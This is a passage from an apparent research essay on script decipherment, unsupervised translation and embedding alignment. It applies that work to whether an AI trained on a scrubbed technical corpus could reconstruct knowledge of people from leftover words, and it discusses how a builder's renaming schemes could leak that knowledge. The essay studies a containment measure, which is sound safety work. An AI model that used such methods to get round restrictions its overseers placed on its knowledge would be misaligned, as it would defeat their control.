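*A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010) recounts how scholars learned to read Ugaritic by 1932, only a few years after archaeologists found the tablets in Syria in the late 1920s. Charles Virolleaud counted only thirty different signs, which suggested an alphabet, and the location suggested a language related to Hebrew. Hans Bauer identified two letters because they behaved like common Hebrew prefixes and suffixes, then looked for words that resembled Hebrew ones, such as the word for "king". He also guessed correctly that a word on an axe meant "axe", but he got the sounds wrong, and Édouard Dhorme corrected them.

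Linear A, the older of the two scripts from Knossos, shares about 60 syllable signs with Linear B. Scholars can therefore guess the pronunciation of much of it but not its meaning, as AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) explains. They can also read its numbers.

Even less is certain about the Indus script, from the Bronze Age cities in what are now Pakistan and north-west India. Its texts typically have fewer than five signs. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) cites a count of 419 different signs, of which 113 occur only once. Scholars don't agree on what language the signs record, or even whether they record one.

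| Script | Text available | Related known language | Names | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear B | More than 2,000 inscriptions by 1952 | Greek | Cretan towns | Pictures of the goods listed |
| Ugaritic | More than 7,000 distinct words today | Hebrew | Gods also named in the Bible | A labeled axe, and the site in Syria |
| Linear A | About 7,500 signs | None confirmed | A few towns, such as Phaistos | Numbers and pictures of goods |
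| Indus | Thousands of very short texts | None agreed | None agreed | Seals, and where they were found |

A known related language seems to matter most, because Linear A has names and context but nobody can read it. Linear A also has much less text than Linear B, though, so four cases aren't enough to settle the question.

A decoder can also find a convincing reading where there is nothing to read. Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, built an artificial set of 3,000 short inscriptions for a fictional administration. The signs stand for things such as gods, guilds and goods, and none represents a sound. A published classifier nevertheless labels the system as syllabic writing.

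Raghavendra then had a program build a key by assigning a letter to each sign, choosing the letters so that as many inscriptions as possible would split into dictionary words. The program's keys split 83% of the inscriptions into English words, 88% into Sanskrit and 68% into Tamil, compared with 6% to 9% for random keys. When the program chose the letters without seeing some of the inscriptions, its keys still split 74% of the unseen ones in English, 61% in Sanskrit and 44% in Tamil. Looser spelling rules raised the Sanskrit figure for unseen inscriptions to 93%, but six versions of that key, each fitted to a different sample, agreed on only 9% of the signs.

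A reasoner could make the same mistake about people by finding an elaborate account of their motives that fits a corpus but is false. It could guard against this by checking whether different samples of the data lead to the same account.

### How much text a code-breaker needs

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1949 how much coded text is enough to identify the key. His "unicity distance" is roughly the length at which only one key is likely to turn the text into sensible language:

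U = H(K)/D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key in bits, and D is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. A simple substitution cipher always replaces a given letter with the same substitute. It has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so H(K) is log₂(26!), or about 88 bits.

If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A common estimate for ordinary English is about 1.5 bits a letter, because a reader can often guess the next letter. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy, which a code-breaker uses to reject wrong keys. The unicity distance is therefore 88/3.2, or about 28 letters.

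For a text of n letters, roughly 2^(88.4 − 3.2n) wrong keys still produce plausible English. That is about 22 million keys at 20 letters and fewer than one, on average, at 28. At 40 letters, the chance that even one wrong key produces plausible English is about one in 800 billion.

A code-breaker who doesn't know which language a text is in needs only slightly more text to decipher it, provided they know all the candidate languages. Choosing among 7,000 languages requires an extra log₂ 7,000, or about 13 bits, of information, which four more letters supply if the languages all have similar alphabets and redundancy. In 2023, three code-breakers read more than fifty lost letters by Mary, Queen of Scots, written in a cipher with about 190 symbols. A library had filed the letters with Italian papers, but they were in French.

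An unknown language is much harder to decode than an unknown cipher, for two reasons. First, the key is a dictionary instead of an alphabet. Matching only 1,000 words to 1,000 meanings allows 1,000! possibilities, so specifying the key takes about 8,500 bits, nearly a hundred times as many bits as the cipher's key. Second, the code-breaker loses most of the redundancy, because rejecting a wrong dictionary requires knowing which statements the writers were likely to make. For example, someone who knows that palaces collect wool can reject a translation in which they collect clouds.

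This second loss is the greater obstacle for a reasoner that has never met people, because it doesn't know what people are likely to say. It would know what is likely to be true of circuits and chemicals, and could use that knowledge to work out the technical words first.

### What machines have deciphered

Snyder and colleagues wrote a program that matched Ugaritic words with Hebrew ones. It found the right Hebrew counterpart for 29 of the 30 letters, and for 60.4% of the words that had a counterpart in Hebrew. A simpler program that treated Ugaritic as Hebrew in a substitution cipher matched 22 letters and 29% of the words correctly. The researchers could identify Hebrew counterparts for only 2,155 of the 7,386 distinct Ugaritic words, so the better program translated about 18% of the vocabulary.

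The program started with a lot of help from Snyder and colleagues. They gave it the Hebrew Bible with the stem, prefix and suffix of every word marked. They also specified that the languages were related, that the script was an alphabet, and where each word ended.

Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, replaced most of the Hebrew grammar with general rules about how related languages differ. For example, matching words usually keep their sounds in the same order. Their neural network translated 65.9% of the Ugaritic words that had Hebrew counterparts. When they removed any one of three components that encoded such rules, accuracy fell to 8.6% or zero.

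The same network produced the first automatic results for Linear B. It found the correct Greek word for 84.7% of Linear B words when every word had a match. In a harder test with 919 Linear B words and only 455 Greek names, it was right for 67.3% of the words that had a match. However, Luo and colleagues took the Greek words from a modern dictionary of Linear B, so the network was choosing among words that scholars already knew to be on the tablets, whereas Ventris had to consider all of Greek and every other language.

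Attempts to read oracle bone script with AI models had mixed results in 2025 and 2026. The script is the earliest known Chinese writing, and having a modern descendant should make it easier to decipher. *Interpretable Oracle Bone Script Decipherment through Radical and Pictographic Analysis with LVLMs* (2025) describes a model that explains how the parts of a sign suggest its meaning, and claims the model can handle signs it wasn't trained on. But *Chronicles-OCR* (2026) found that general models consistently failed to match oracle bone signs with modern characters, even when the researchers drew a box around the sign. Kimi K2.5, one of the models tested, scored 0.78 at reading passages in regular script and 0.06 in oracle bone script, though stronger models have come out since.

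In June 2026, Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have read Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. He guessed that a word in a prayer came from a root meaning "to dwell", then used AI-built programs to test the idea on the other texts. According to Mint's *Cracking the code*, he assigned sounds to 40 signs and compiled a list of 408 words. Experts were still reviewing the claim in July. Raghavendra's false readings are a good reason to wait for their verdict, because chance matches are easy to find in such a small corpus.

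None of these programs found a related language on its own. People supplied Hebrew, Greek or modern Chinese, and Di Mino supplied the guess that Linear A was Semitic. This is mildly reassuring if a corpus contains no ordinary language, but not if its builder has left in some English.

### Messages written for strangers

People who wrote in scripts that are now lost had no reason to make them easy for strangers to decode. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal tried to make decoding as easy as possible in Lincos, a language for radio messages that he published in 1960. It starts with pulses that stand for numbers, and the reader is meant to infer what the signs for "equals" and "plus" mean from many examples. After logic and time, Lincos covers behaviour. One character asks another to solve an equation, hears the answer and replies "good" or "bad". Freudenthal kept these words separate from "true"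 and "false" so that a reader could work out that people judge what others do.

If Lincos works, a reader could start from arithmetic and learn about human psychology without any outside knowledge of people. Human readers can't test this properly, because they already know what approval is. A model trained from scratch on mathematics alone would be a better test subject.

In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a picture of 1,679 bits towards a distant star cluster. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, there are very few ways to arrange the bits in a rectangle. The picture includes the atomic numbers of five elements found in DNA and the outline of a person. A number beside the outline gives the person's height as 14 wavelengths of the signal, or about 1.76 metres.

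A computer can find a message's layout without understanding the message. In *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026) scored every width from 10 to 100 by how simple the resulting picture was. A width of 11 had the best raw score, but the correct width of 23 ranked first after they compared each width with shuffled versions of the message.

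Similar methods did much worse with khipu, the knotted cords on which Andean peoples kept records. When Zenil and Uthamacumaran hid which cord hung from which, they recovered 8.75% of the links, against 7.87% expected by chance. A layout is evidently much easier to recover when the sender wants strangers to find it.

Recognizing what a picture shows is a separate problem. In 1961, Frank Drake, the main designer of the Arecibo message, mailed a similar 551-bit picture to fellow scientists, and only one of them, Bernard Oliver, is said to have decoded it.

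The astrophysicist René Heller had more success in 2016, when he published an invented alien message and asked the public six questions about its senders. The message had 1,902,341 bits (7 × 359 × 757), which formed seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. In less than six weeks, 66 people or teams solved it, according to the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016), and about 30 others sent answers that were partly wrong. Nobody knows how many gave up. The solvers worked out that the aliens were 2.45 metres tall and lived for 180 years.

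Heller's fictional aliens measured time in units of 50 years, based on their distance from Earth, when they could have used the period of the radio wave. He explained that this choice showed they already knew about us. A unit can therefore be evidence of what its users know, although Heller didn't have to infer this because he had invented the aliens.

"A Sign in Space" was harder to decode. The artist Daniela de Paulis designed it with a small team, and a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it on 24 May 2023. The message was only a few kilobytes long, and 400,000 people downloaded it within a week, according to Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars*. Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli found the solution more than a year later, in June 2024.

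The data formed a picture of 625 scattered points that looked like a star map. The Chaffins treated it as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a theory the scientists in Yudkowsky's story also consider. Their program divided the grid into two-by-two blocks and, wherever a block contained exactly one point, moved that point a quarter turn around the block. After 6,625 steps the points formed diagrams of five amino acids for a single frame, then scattered again. Ken Chaffin explains in DePaulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that clusters of one, six, seven and eight points stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen.

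That reading is hard to doubt, because scattered points would almost never form five real molecules by accident. But nobody knows for certain what the senders meant by the molecules. De Paulis left this open on purpose, and participants have kept debating it.

Every decoder in these projects was human and shared the sender's science and conventions. Oxygen has eight protons everywhere, but drawing a double bond as two parallel lines is a convention of human chemists. A reasoner trained on a technical corpus would have learned both, so these cases suggest that it would decode a message's physical content, such as molecules or body heights, about as well as the public did. They also suggest that even readers who share the sender's culture may have to guess what the sender wanted.

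### Anchors in a technical corpus

A technical corpus is more like the tripod tablet than Linear A. It has trillions of tokens, compared with Linear A's 7,500 signs, and many of its words appear beside something a reasoner could understand without knowing any people. Chemical names appear beside formulas, and in the temperature script described earlier, the word "Freezing" labels everything below zero degrees. Running a program also shows what it does, whatever its author named the parts.

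Words about minds have fewer anchors of this kind. A reasoner could notice that "sorry" tends to come before a refusal and use the word correctly, but it couldn't learn what regret is from any measurement in the corpus. Research on translation without dictionaries can partly answer whether it could work that out from how the word relates to other words.

A builder who replaces a name such as "patient" with the same random string in every file has only made a substitution cipher out of words. One overlooked file containing both the name and its replacement would reveal the match, much as a bilingual tablet helps decipher a lost script. Using a different random string in each file at least prevents a reasoner from combining evidence about a name across the corpus.

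## How meaning can be recovered from structure alone

Replacing each human word with its own random string preserves the relations between the words. The string for "patient" still tends to appear near the string for "clinic" and far from the string for "voltage". Researchers have used such relations to translate between languages without a dictionary and between the internal representations of different models, and to match pictures with words. A system could also use them to work out human terms that nothing in its corpus explains.

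### Matching by distance

Suppose A and B are 1 unit apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 2.5 apart. Someone has an exact copy of this triangle without the letters. The three letters can be placed on the points in six ways, but only one gives the right distances. C is the point opposite the shortest side, and B is the end of that side nearer to C.

If all three distances are equal, all six labelings fit, and no amount of intelligence can show which is right. If only two are equal, two labelings fit. Someone who has only the distances can't detect a swap that leaves them all unchanged.

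The copy doesn't have to be exact. If its distances are 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6, the correct labeling has a total squared error of 0.03, while the next best, which swaps A and B, has 0.73. The harder problem is the number of possible labelings, which is 3.6 million for ten items and about 10¹⁵⁸ for 100, so a computer needs some way to avoid checking them all.

### Laying one language on another

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, image or other item. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each word is a point and a language is a cloud of points. The cloud's orientation is arbitrary, but the distances between points reflect how similarly the words are used. In English, "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane", and the same is true of their Spanish translations.

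Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used this similarity to translate words without a single known pair. Their method has five steps:

1. Train embeddings of 300 numbers per word on Wikipedia, separately for each language, and keep the 200,000 most frequent words.
2. Find a rough rotation W. One network learns to distinguish rotated English points from Spanish ones, while W changes to make that as hard as possible.
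3. Apply W and collect pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbor. These pairs form a provisional dictionary.
4. Calculate the rotation that best fits those pairs, and repeat steps 3 and 4 if this helps.
5. Translate each word by choosing the closest word in the other language, with a correction for words that are close to almost everything.

The fourth step is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Let the columns of X be the English embeddings in the provisional dictionary and the columns of Y their Spanish partners. The best W is

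W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ = SVD(YXᵀ)

Here "argmin" means the W that makes the total squared gap smallest, chosen from rotations and reflections, which leave all distances unchanged. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection Vᵀ, a stretch Σ, and another rotation or reflection U. Removing the stretch leaves W = UVᵀ.

For example, take two English words at (1, 0) and (0, 2) whose Spanish partners are at (0, 1) and (−2, 0). YXᵀ has rows (0, −4) and (1, 0). Its stretches are 4 and 1, and removing them leaves a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which moves each English point exactly onto its Spanish partner.

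The correction in the fifth step replaces ordinary cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, with

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the other language. A word in a crowded part of the cloud has a high r, so the method proposes it less often.

Conneau and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 words per language and counted how often its first choice was correct. For comparison, they computed the Procrustes rotation from a real dictionary of 5,000 words.

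| English to | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

A random guess among 200,000 words would almost never be right, so even the figure for Chinese is far above chance. The rough rotation from the second step, without refinement or the correction for crowding, translated only 18.5% of words correctly into Chinese and 69.8% into Spanish.

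### Distant languages and mismatched text

The method depends on the two clouds having nearly the same shape, and often they don't. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić reproduced the result for Spanish and then tried other languages in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018). Accuracy from English was 47% for Polish, 45% for Hungarian and 33% for Turkish, but below 0.1% for Estonian, Finnish and Greek. A Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words didn't help. Translation from Estonian to Finnish, a closely related language, was right 30% of the time, so neither language is impossible to match.

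The subject matter of the text was just as important. Søgaard and colleagues trained embeddings on parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. English and Spanish embeddings matched well when both came from the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when they came from different kinds. It also fell to zero when the researchers trained the two sets with different algorithms.

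Some of these failures occurred because the method didn't find the right rotation, even though it existed. In about one run in ten, the results for Estonian, Finnish and Greek were about as good as those for Turkish. Using 40 numbers per word instead of 300 also raised accuracy for these three languages to between 14% and 24%, though it reduced accuracy for Spanish to 50%. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) found that the neighbor relations of two languages become more alike with fewer numbers per word, which probably explains the improvement.

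When Søgaard and colleagues started with a small hint, the words spelled identically in both languages (such as some names), accuracy rose even further, to 28% for Finnish, 31% for Estonian and 43% for Greek.

Later work has confirmed that matching works better when the clouds have similar shapes. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2022) found that accuracy tended to be lower for languages whose embeddings were less similar in shape to English, even when the method started with 200 known pairs. *GRI* (2023) cites several other studies in which the assumption of similar shapes fails when the subject matter differs or the languages are very different.

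### Whether different models converge

Matching would be much easier if all capable models represented the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that their representations are becoming more alike, even when some models learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's idea that an ideal reality lies behind what people sense. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to favor simple solutions.

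To compare a language model with a vision model, Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They listed each picture's nearest neighbors according to the vision model and each caption's nearest neighbors according to the language model, then measured how much the lists overlapped. Better language models produced lists that overlapped more with those of vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbors, and they left open whether that is a lot.

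Huh and colleagues' clearest example of convergence is colour. Models trained on text arrange colour words roughly the way people perceive colours, with similar colours close together. The researchers got roughly the same arrangement by counting how often colours appeared near each other in photographs.

Several papers have disputed how to read such comparisons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) showed that some scores rise with model size for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. Embeddings with more numbers can look more similar by chance, and deeper models have more layers from which a researcher can pick the best match. After a correction based on shuffled data, scores that compare all distances at once no longer grew much with model size, but the overlap between nearest neighbors still did. In response, *From Plato to Aristotle*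 (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argued that how the correction treats the best-matching layers can itself remove growth with size, so broader convergence remains possible.

Gröger's group also found that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart they are, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. This would weaken any method that relies on exact distances, but knowing only which items are neighbors can sometimes be enough to identify them. In the first triangle above, all three points can be identified because B is the nearest neighbor of both other points, A is the nearest neighbor of one, and C is the nearest neighbor of none.

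Similarity also doesn't have to come from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612, so some of the resemblance comes from building models in similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that matching patterns may be spurious unless something establishes what each representation is about.

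Models trained on large amounts of human text and pictures therefore seem to share some local structure, but the evidence that they share one overall map of reality is weak. The evidence is even weaker for a system trained only on technical data. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, and say that special-purpose systems might not converge.

### Translating between models, and from pictures to words

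Two experiments tested whether the shared structure is enough to match items without any known pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates one model's embeddings of short passages into another's. They trained it on embeddings of a million passages from each model, with no passages in common. As in Conneau's method, a network learned to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. The training also required embeddings to stay close to the original when translated into the other model's space and back, and to keep their relations to each other.

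Across 20 combinations of five text models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one out of 8,192 in 82% to 100% of cases. Some combinations were easy because the models were built from the same earlier network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. But vec2vec also worked with unrelated models, where untranslated embeddings did no better than chance. From translated embeddings of 50 company emails, the researchers recovered text that a language model judged to reveal something about the original in up to 80% of cases.

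The weak results are just as informative for a corpus builder. When Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the models. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. In a test with less data, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from one of the models and 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

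Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched pictures with words by a larger version of the triangle puzzle. They averaged the embeddings of many pictures of each kind of thing, such as cats, and did the same for short descriptions. They then looked for the matching π that minimizes

Σ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j))

where Xᵢⱼ is the distance between two kinds of picture, Y gives the distances between descriptions, and l measures how much two distances differ.

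With ten categories, most models did better than the 10% accuracy expected by chance. DINOv2, a vision model trained on pictures without captions, reached 80% on one set and 100% on another. But the search for the best matching has to be nearly perfect. In one comparison, the best matching was entirely correct, while two standard methods that failed to find it were only 34% and 38% accurate.

Schnaus and colleagues chose categories whose distances from one another agreed well between pictures and words, which they could only do by knowing the correct matches. Even so, accuracy fell as the sets grew. Doubling the number of items also multiplies the computation their method needs by about 32. They consider a match very unlikely for ideas such as freedom of speech, which appear in language but not in pictures.

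### How much common ground translation needs

Researchers who hope to translate whale sounds face a problem similar to that of a system without human language, because whales and people talk about different things. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when translation is possible in such cases.

One example has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (tiny crustaceans). The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it means "shark". "Eog" shares a sentence with "siarc", as "salmon" does with "sharks", so it means "salmon", which leaves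 "herring" for "bennog".

In the general version, each language describes a network of relations. The target language has n items with an average of d relations each, the source language has r of those items, and α measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 to 1. With m source sentences, the error of the most plausible translation is at most about

log n/(α²d) + (1/α)√(r log n/m)

up to a constant factor. More text shrinks only the second term. The first shrinks when each item has more relations or the networks agree more. If agreement halves, each item needs four times as many relations to keep the first term the same. Errors can remain even with unlimited text, for instance if the network contains several identical triangles of relations that a translator can't tell apart.

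A second model assumes that neither language contains nonsense, such as dying three times tomorrow, so a translator can reject any translation that would produce it. In both models, richer languages are easier to translate. The experiments used small artificial languages, so they support the mathematics more than they support any prediction about whales. Some topics may also have no human counterpart. If whales discuss what they sense by sonar, even a perfect translator might have to write "something about echolocation".

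### What a technical system could match human words to

In all the experiments on real data, both sides of the match were human language or pictures that people had taken and sorted, so applying their results to a technical corpus is an inference. Matching needs two sides, so a system that found leftover human terms in such a corpus would have to align them with something else it knows, such as physics, biology or the behaviour of programs.

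Function names such as "delete" and "sort" are the easiest case, because a system can match them to what the programs do. Organ names might also be fairly easy if the corpus includes the anatomy of other apes. Each organ has many relations to other organs, and these relations are almost the same in people and apes, so both d and α are high. Left and right would be harder to tell apart, because swapping them preserves most of the relations in the body, though not the positions of the heart and liver.

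Colour words show how a counterpart can be missing from one part of a corpus and present in another. Wavelengths of light form a line with red at one end and violet at the other, but people see purple as close to both red and blue. If a system tried to match colour words to wavelengths, the two arrangements wouldn't match. If it also had the colour-matching curves from lighting standards, it could reconstruct how people arrange colours and try matching the words to that instead.

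A rating scale from "terrible" to "excellent" has much the same structure in reverse, so the relations between its points may not show which end people like. A program's sorting rule could show this even if the words had been removed, for example if the program lists the highest-rated products first.

Emotions have the fewest counterparts in physics, but technical fields contain formal substitutes for some of them. In decision theory, "regret" is the difference between the result someone got and the best one they could have had. A system could match the ordinary word to this quantity because both concern past choices and better alternatives. It could then predict roughly when people feel regret, but not how strongly they feel it or what they do to avoid it. Words such as "embarrassment" depend mostly on other social words, so a system with no data on social animals might have nothing to match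 them to, or might match them to an unrelated concept with a similar structure.

Words can be harmful even when a system can't match them to anything in physics or biology. From records of how people responded to error messages, the system could still learn when "sorry" keeps users from giving up.

Matching entirely without known pairs would probably fail in most cases. If parliamentary debates in English don't match medical documents in Spanish, leftover button labels are unlikely to match equations about fluids. A well-cleaned corpus might also contain too few human terms, as in the vec2vec test with 10,000 embeddings. Huh and colleagues also suggest that two representations can align only as far as their data share information.

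But a system with a technical corpus would rarely have to match words without any known pairs. The numbers, formulas and program outputs beside many of its words can serve as starting points, as identically spelled words did for Finnish. Conneau and colleagues mention an earlier method that worked well with as few as twenty known word pairs. Finding the last few files that connect human words to measurable things may therefore matter more to a builder than renaming another million variables.

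## What models trained on code and science have been found to know about people

Researchers have tested many code and science models for knowledge of people, usually by checking them for stereotypes. A corpus builder also needs to know where that knowledge came from. General pretraining could account for all of it, so the most useful evidence comes from models trained from scratch on technical data.

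A test also needs a good comparison. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's embeddings. They compared three code models with BERT, which was trained only on English text. One task was to label parts of a Java program's syntax, where guessing would be 5% accurate. The probe for BERT was 90% accurate, and the probes for the code models were 86% to 93% accurate.

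Karmakar and Robbes doubted that BERT had encoded so much about code, and thought it more likely that the code models had encoded these properties less well than expected. A probe trained on 10,000 labeled examples may also learn a good deal by itself. On another task, spotting misspelled data types, one code model's probe did better with 100 examples than BERT's with 10,000. Researchers who probe a code model for knowledge of people should therefore also probe a model that can't have that knowledge, and compare how many examples each probe needs.

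### A model trained only on GitHub

StarCoderBase, the base model for StarCoder, is the cleanest older case because Li and colleagues trained it from scratch on GitHub data alone. They compared it with several models, including LLaMA-13B, a model of similar size trained mainly on web text.

| Test | Guessing | StarCoderBase | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: prefers a meaningful ending to an unrelated one | 50% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
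| StereoSet: prefers a stereotyped ending to its opposite | 50% | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 34.2% | 46.9% |
| CoQA: questions about a passage (score from 0 to 1) | Near 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

StereoSet consists of incomplete sentences with three possible endings. One sentence describes a housekeeper, who could be "Mexican" (the stereotype), "Italian" (its opposite) or "computer" (unrelated). To reject "computer", a model mostly needs to know which words can describe a person, so the first row of the table measures knowledge of English more than knowledge of people.

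The second row measures something closer to knowledge of people. StarCoderBase chose the stereotype 5.5 percentage points more often than chance, compared with 13.4 for LLaMA. The test has about 2,100 sentences of this kind, so luck would rarely move the score by more than about two points. StarCoderBase chose the stereotype most often for gender (58.8%) and least often for professions (53.2%).

Li and colleagues present the low stereotype score as good behaviour and point out that it doesn't just reflect poor language ability, since StarCoderBase was nearly as good as LLaMA at rejecting unrelated endings. A corpus builder can read the result as mildly encouraging, because the model learned to handle English sentences while picking up fewer of the associations people make between groups and traits. But even a score of exactly 50% wouldn't prove that a model hadn't learned the stereotypes,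 because a model that had learned them all but showed no preference for them would score the same.

MMLU covers the humanities and social sciences as well as science and mathematics. If a model can answer some questions and guesses the rest, StarCoderBase's score of 34.2% means that it can answer about 12% without guessing, compared with 29% for LLaMA-13B. The overall score combines subjects such as psychology and computer science, so StarCoderBase's advantage over guessing could come entirely from technical subjects.

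In CoQA, the model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it. The score measures how much the words in its answers overlap with those in the correct answers. Since the passage contains most of what the model needs, CoQA tests reading more than prior knowledge.

StarCoderBase did about as well as guessing on two tests of legal reasoning. It correctly answered 19% of questions from a law school entrance exam, where guessing gives 20%, and 53.2% of questions about which of two court cases better supports an argument, where guessing gives 50%. OPT, a general model more than ten times as large, also scored 53.2% on the second test, so that test was hard for models of that time in general, not just for code models.

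The main problem with StarCoderBase as evidence is that roughly one fifth of its training data is natural language. It trained on a trillion tokens, so that fifth amounts to about 200 billion, counting repeats. GPT-3, a general model, trained on about 300 billion tokens in total. Much of StarCoderBase's prose comes from bug reports in which people complain, apologize and thank each other. The prose probably accounts for most of the model's ability in English and perhaps for all of its stereotypes. A model trained without it might score close to chance on every row of the table, but these results can't show whether it would.

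Unlike StarCoderBase, the code model CodeGen-Multi was trained on general text before code. It scored lower than StarCoderBase on both knowledge tests, with 27.8% on MMLU and 0.59 on CoQA, but chose stereotypes more often (61.3%). The comparison covers only two models, which also differ in other ways, but it suggests that stereotypes depend more on the kind of text used to train a model than on the model's general knowledge.

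Petty (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, training models on different mixtures of code and natural language while holding the rest of the training fixed. More code improved results in mathematics and on tasks with structured output, but could harm results on tasks that measure real-world knowledge. This fits the idea that models learn less about the world from code than from the prose it replaces, though real-world knowledge includes much besides people.

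### Social bias in code that models write

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, also looked for knowledge of people in the programs that models write. They gave each model two complete functions, one that picks out bad cars and one that picks out delicious apples. The model then had to complete a third function from its first line, such as `find_sick_people(people, ethnicity)`. They used 392 such prompts and took ten completions of each. A classifier trained on human judgments counted a completion as biased if it singled out a real group, for example by treating everyone whose ethnicity is "Hispanic" as disgusting.

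| Model | Parameters | Biased completions |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 350 million | 9.4% |
| CodeGen | 2.7 billion | 45.2% |
| CodeGen | 6.1 billion | 62.7% |
| InCoder | 1.3 billion | 23.5% |
| InCoder | 6.7 billion | 32.6% |
| Codex | Over 100 billion | 82.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to learn more social bias. The increase is large, but the models may not have learned the bias from code, because CodeGen and Codex both had general pretraining too. The prompts also name a demographic attribute and require a judgment, so a model only has to fill in a plausible value.

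Larger models are also better at completing any prompt. The smallest CodeGen solved 12.8% of ordinary programming problems on the first attempt, and the largest solved 26.1%. A small model that writes broken or irrelevant code will rarely count as biased. The largest CodeGen produced about as many biased completions for positive adjectives (63.6%) as for the main list of negative ones (62.8%), which suggests it was largely following the pattern of the two examples. Liu and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also asking for awful cars of a given colour and counting how often each model named a colour.

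InCoder is more informative about technical data because its developers trained it from scratch on public code and posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It evidently learned from this data that "Hispanic" is a possible value of "ethnicity". That is a fact about how people classify each other, and a model could learn it from the options in a registration form, for example.

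There is much less evidence that InCoder learned a consistent prejudice. With one list of negative adjectives, its code singled out white people 24% less often than Black people, but with another, it singled out Black people 66% less often than white people. These results could reasonably mean that the model had learned which words belong in the slot, but no stable association between particular groups and adjectives.

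Later studies used more realistic tasks. In *Bias Unveiled*, Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write functions for 343 decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit or would suit a career in journalism. They then ran each function on imaginary people who were identical except for one attribute. If f is the function, p and p′ are two values of a protected attribute such as gender, and x is everything else, the function is biased when

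f(x, p) ≠ f(x, p′)

The share of biased programs ranged from 28% for CodeLlama to 61% for GPT-3.5. One program treated transgender people as unsuitable to be journalists. This method doesn't rely on a classifier to judge the code, but the prompts list seven demographic attributes and their possible values, so a model can produce a biased function without having learned beforehand that any of these groups exist.

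Rabbi, Ling and colleagues extended this work in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They found that asking models to reason about fairness, or to act as a fair developer, increased the bias, perhaps because it drew attention to the demographic attributes. Their highest bias score, 60.58%, is the same as GPT-3.5's in the earlier paper, so it probably isn't a newer model's score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT wrote functions for assessing credit risk in which an applicant's sex affected the result. Letting it choose which attributes to use reduced the bias for some of them but didn't eliminate it.

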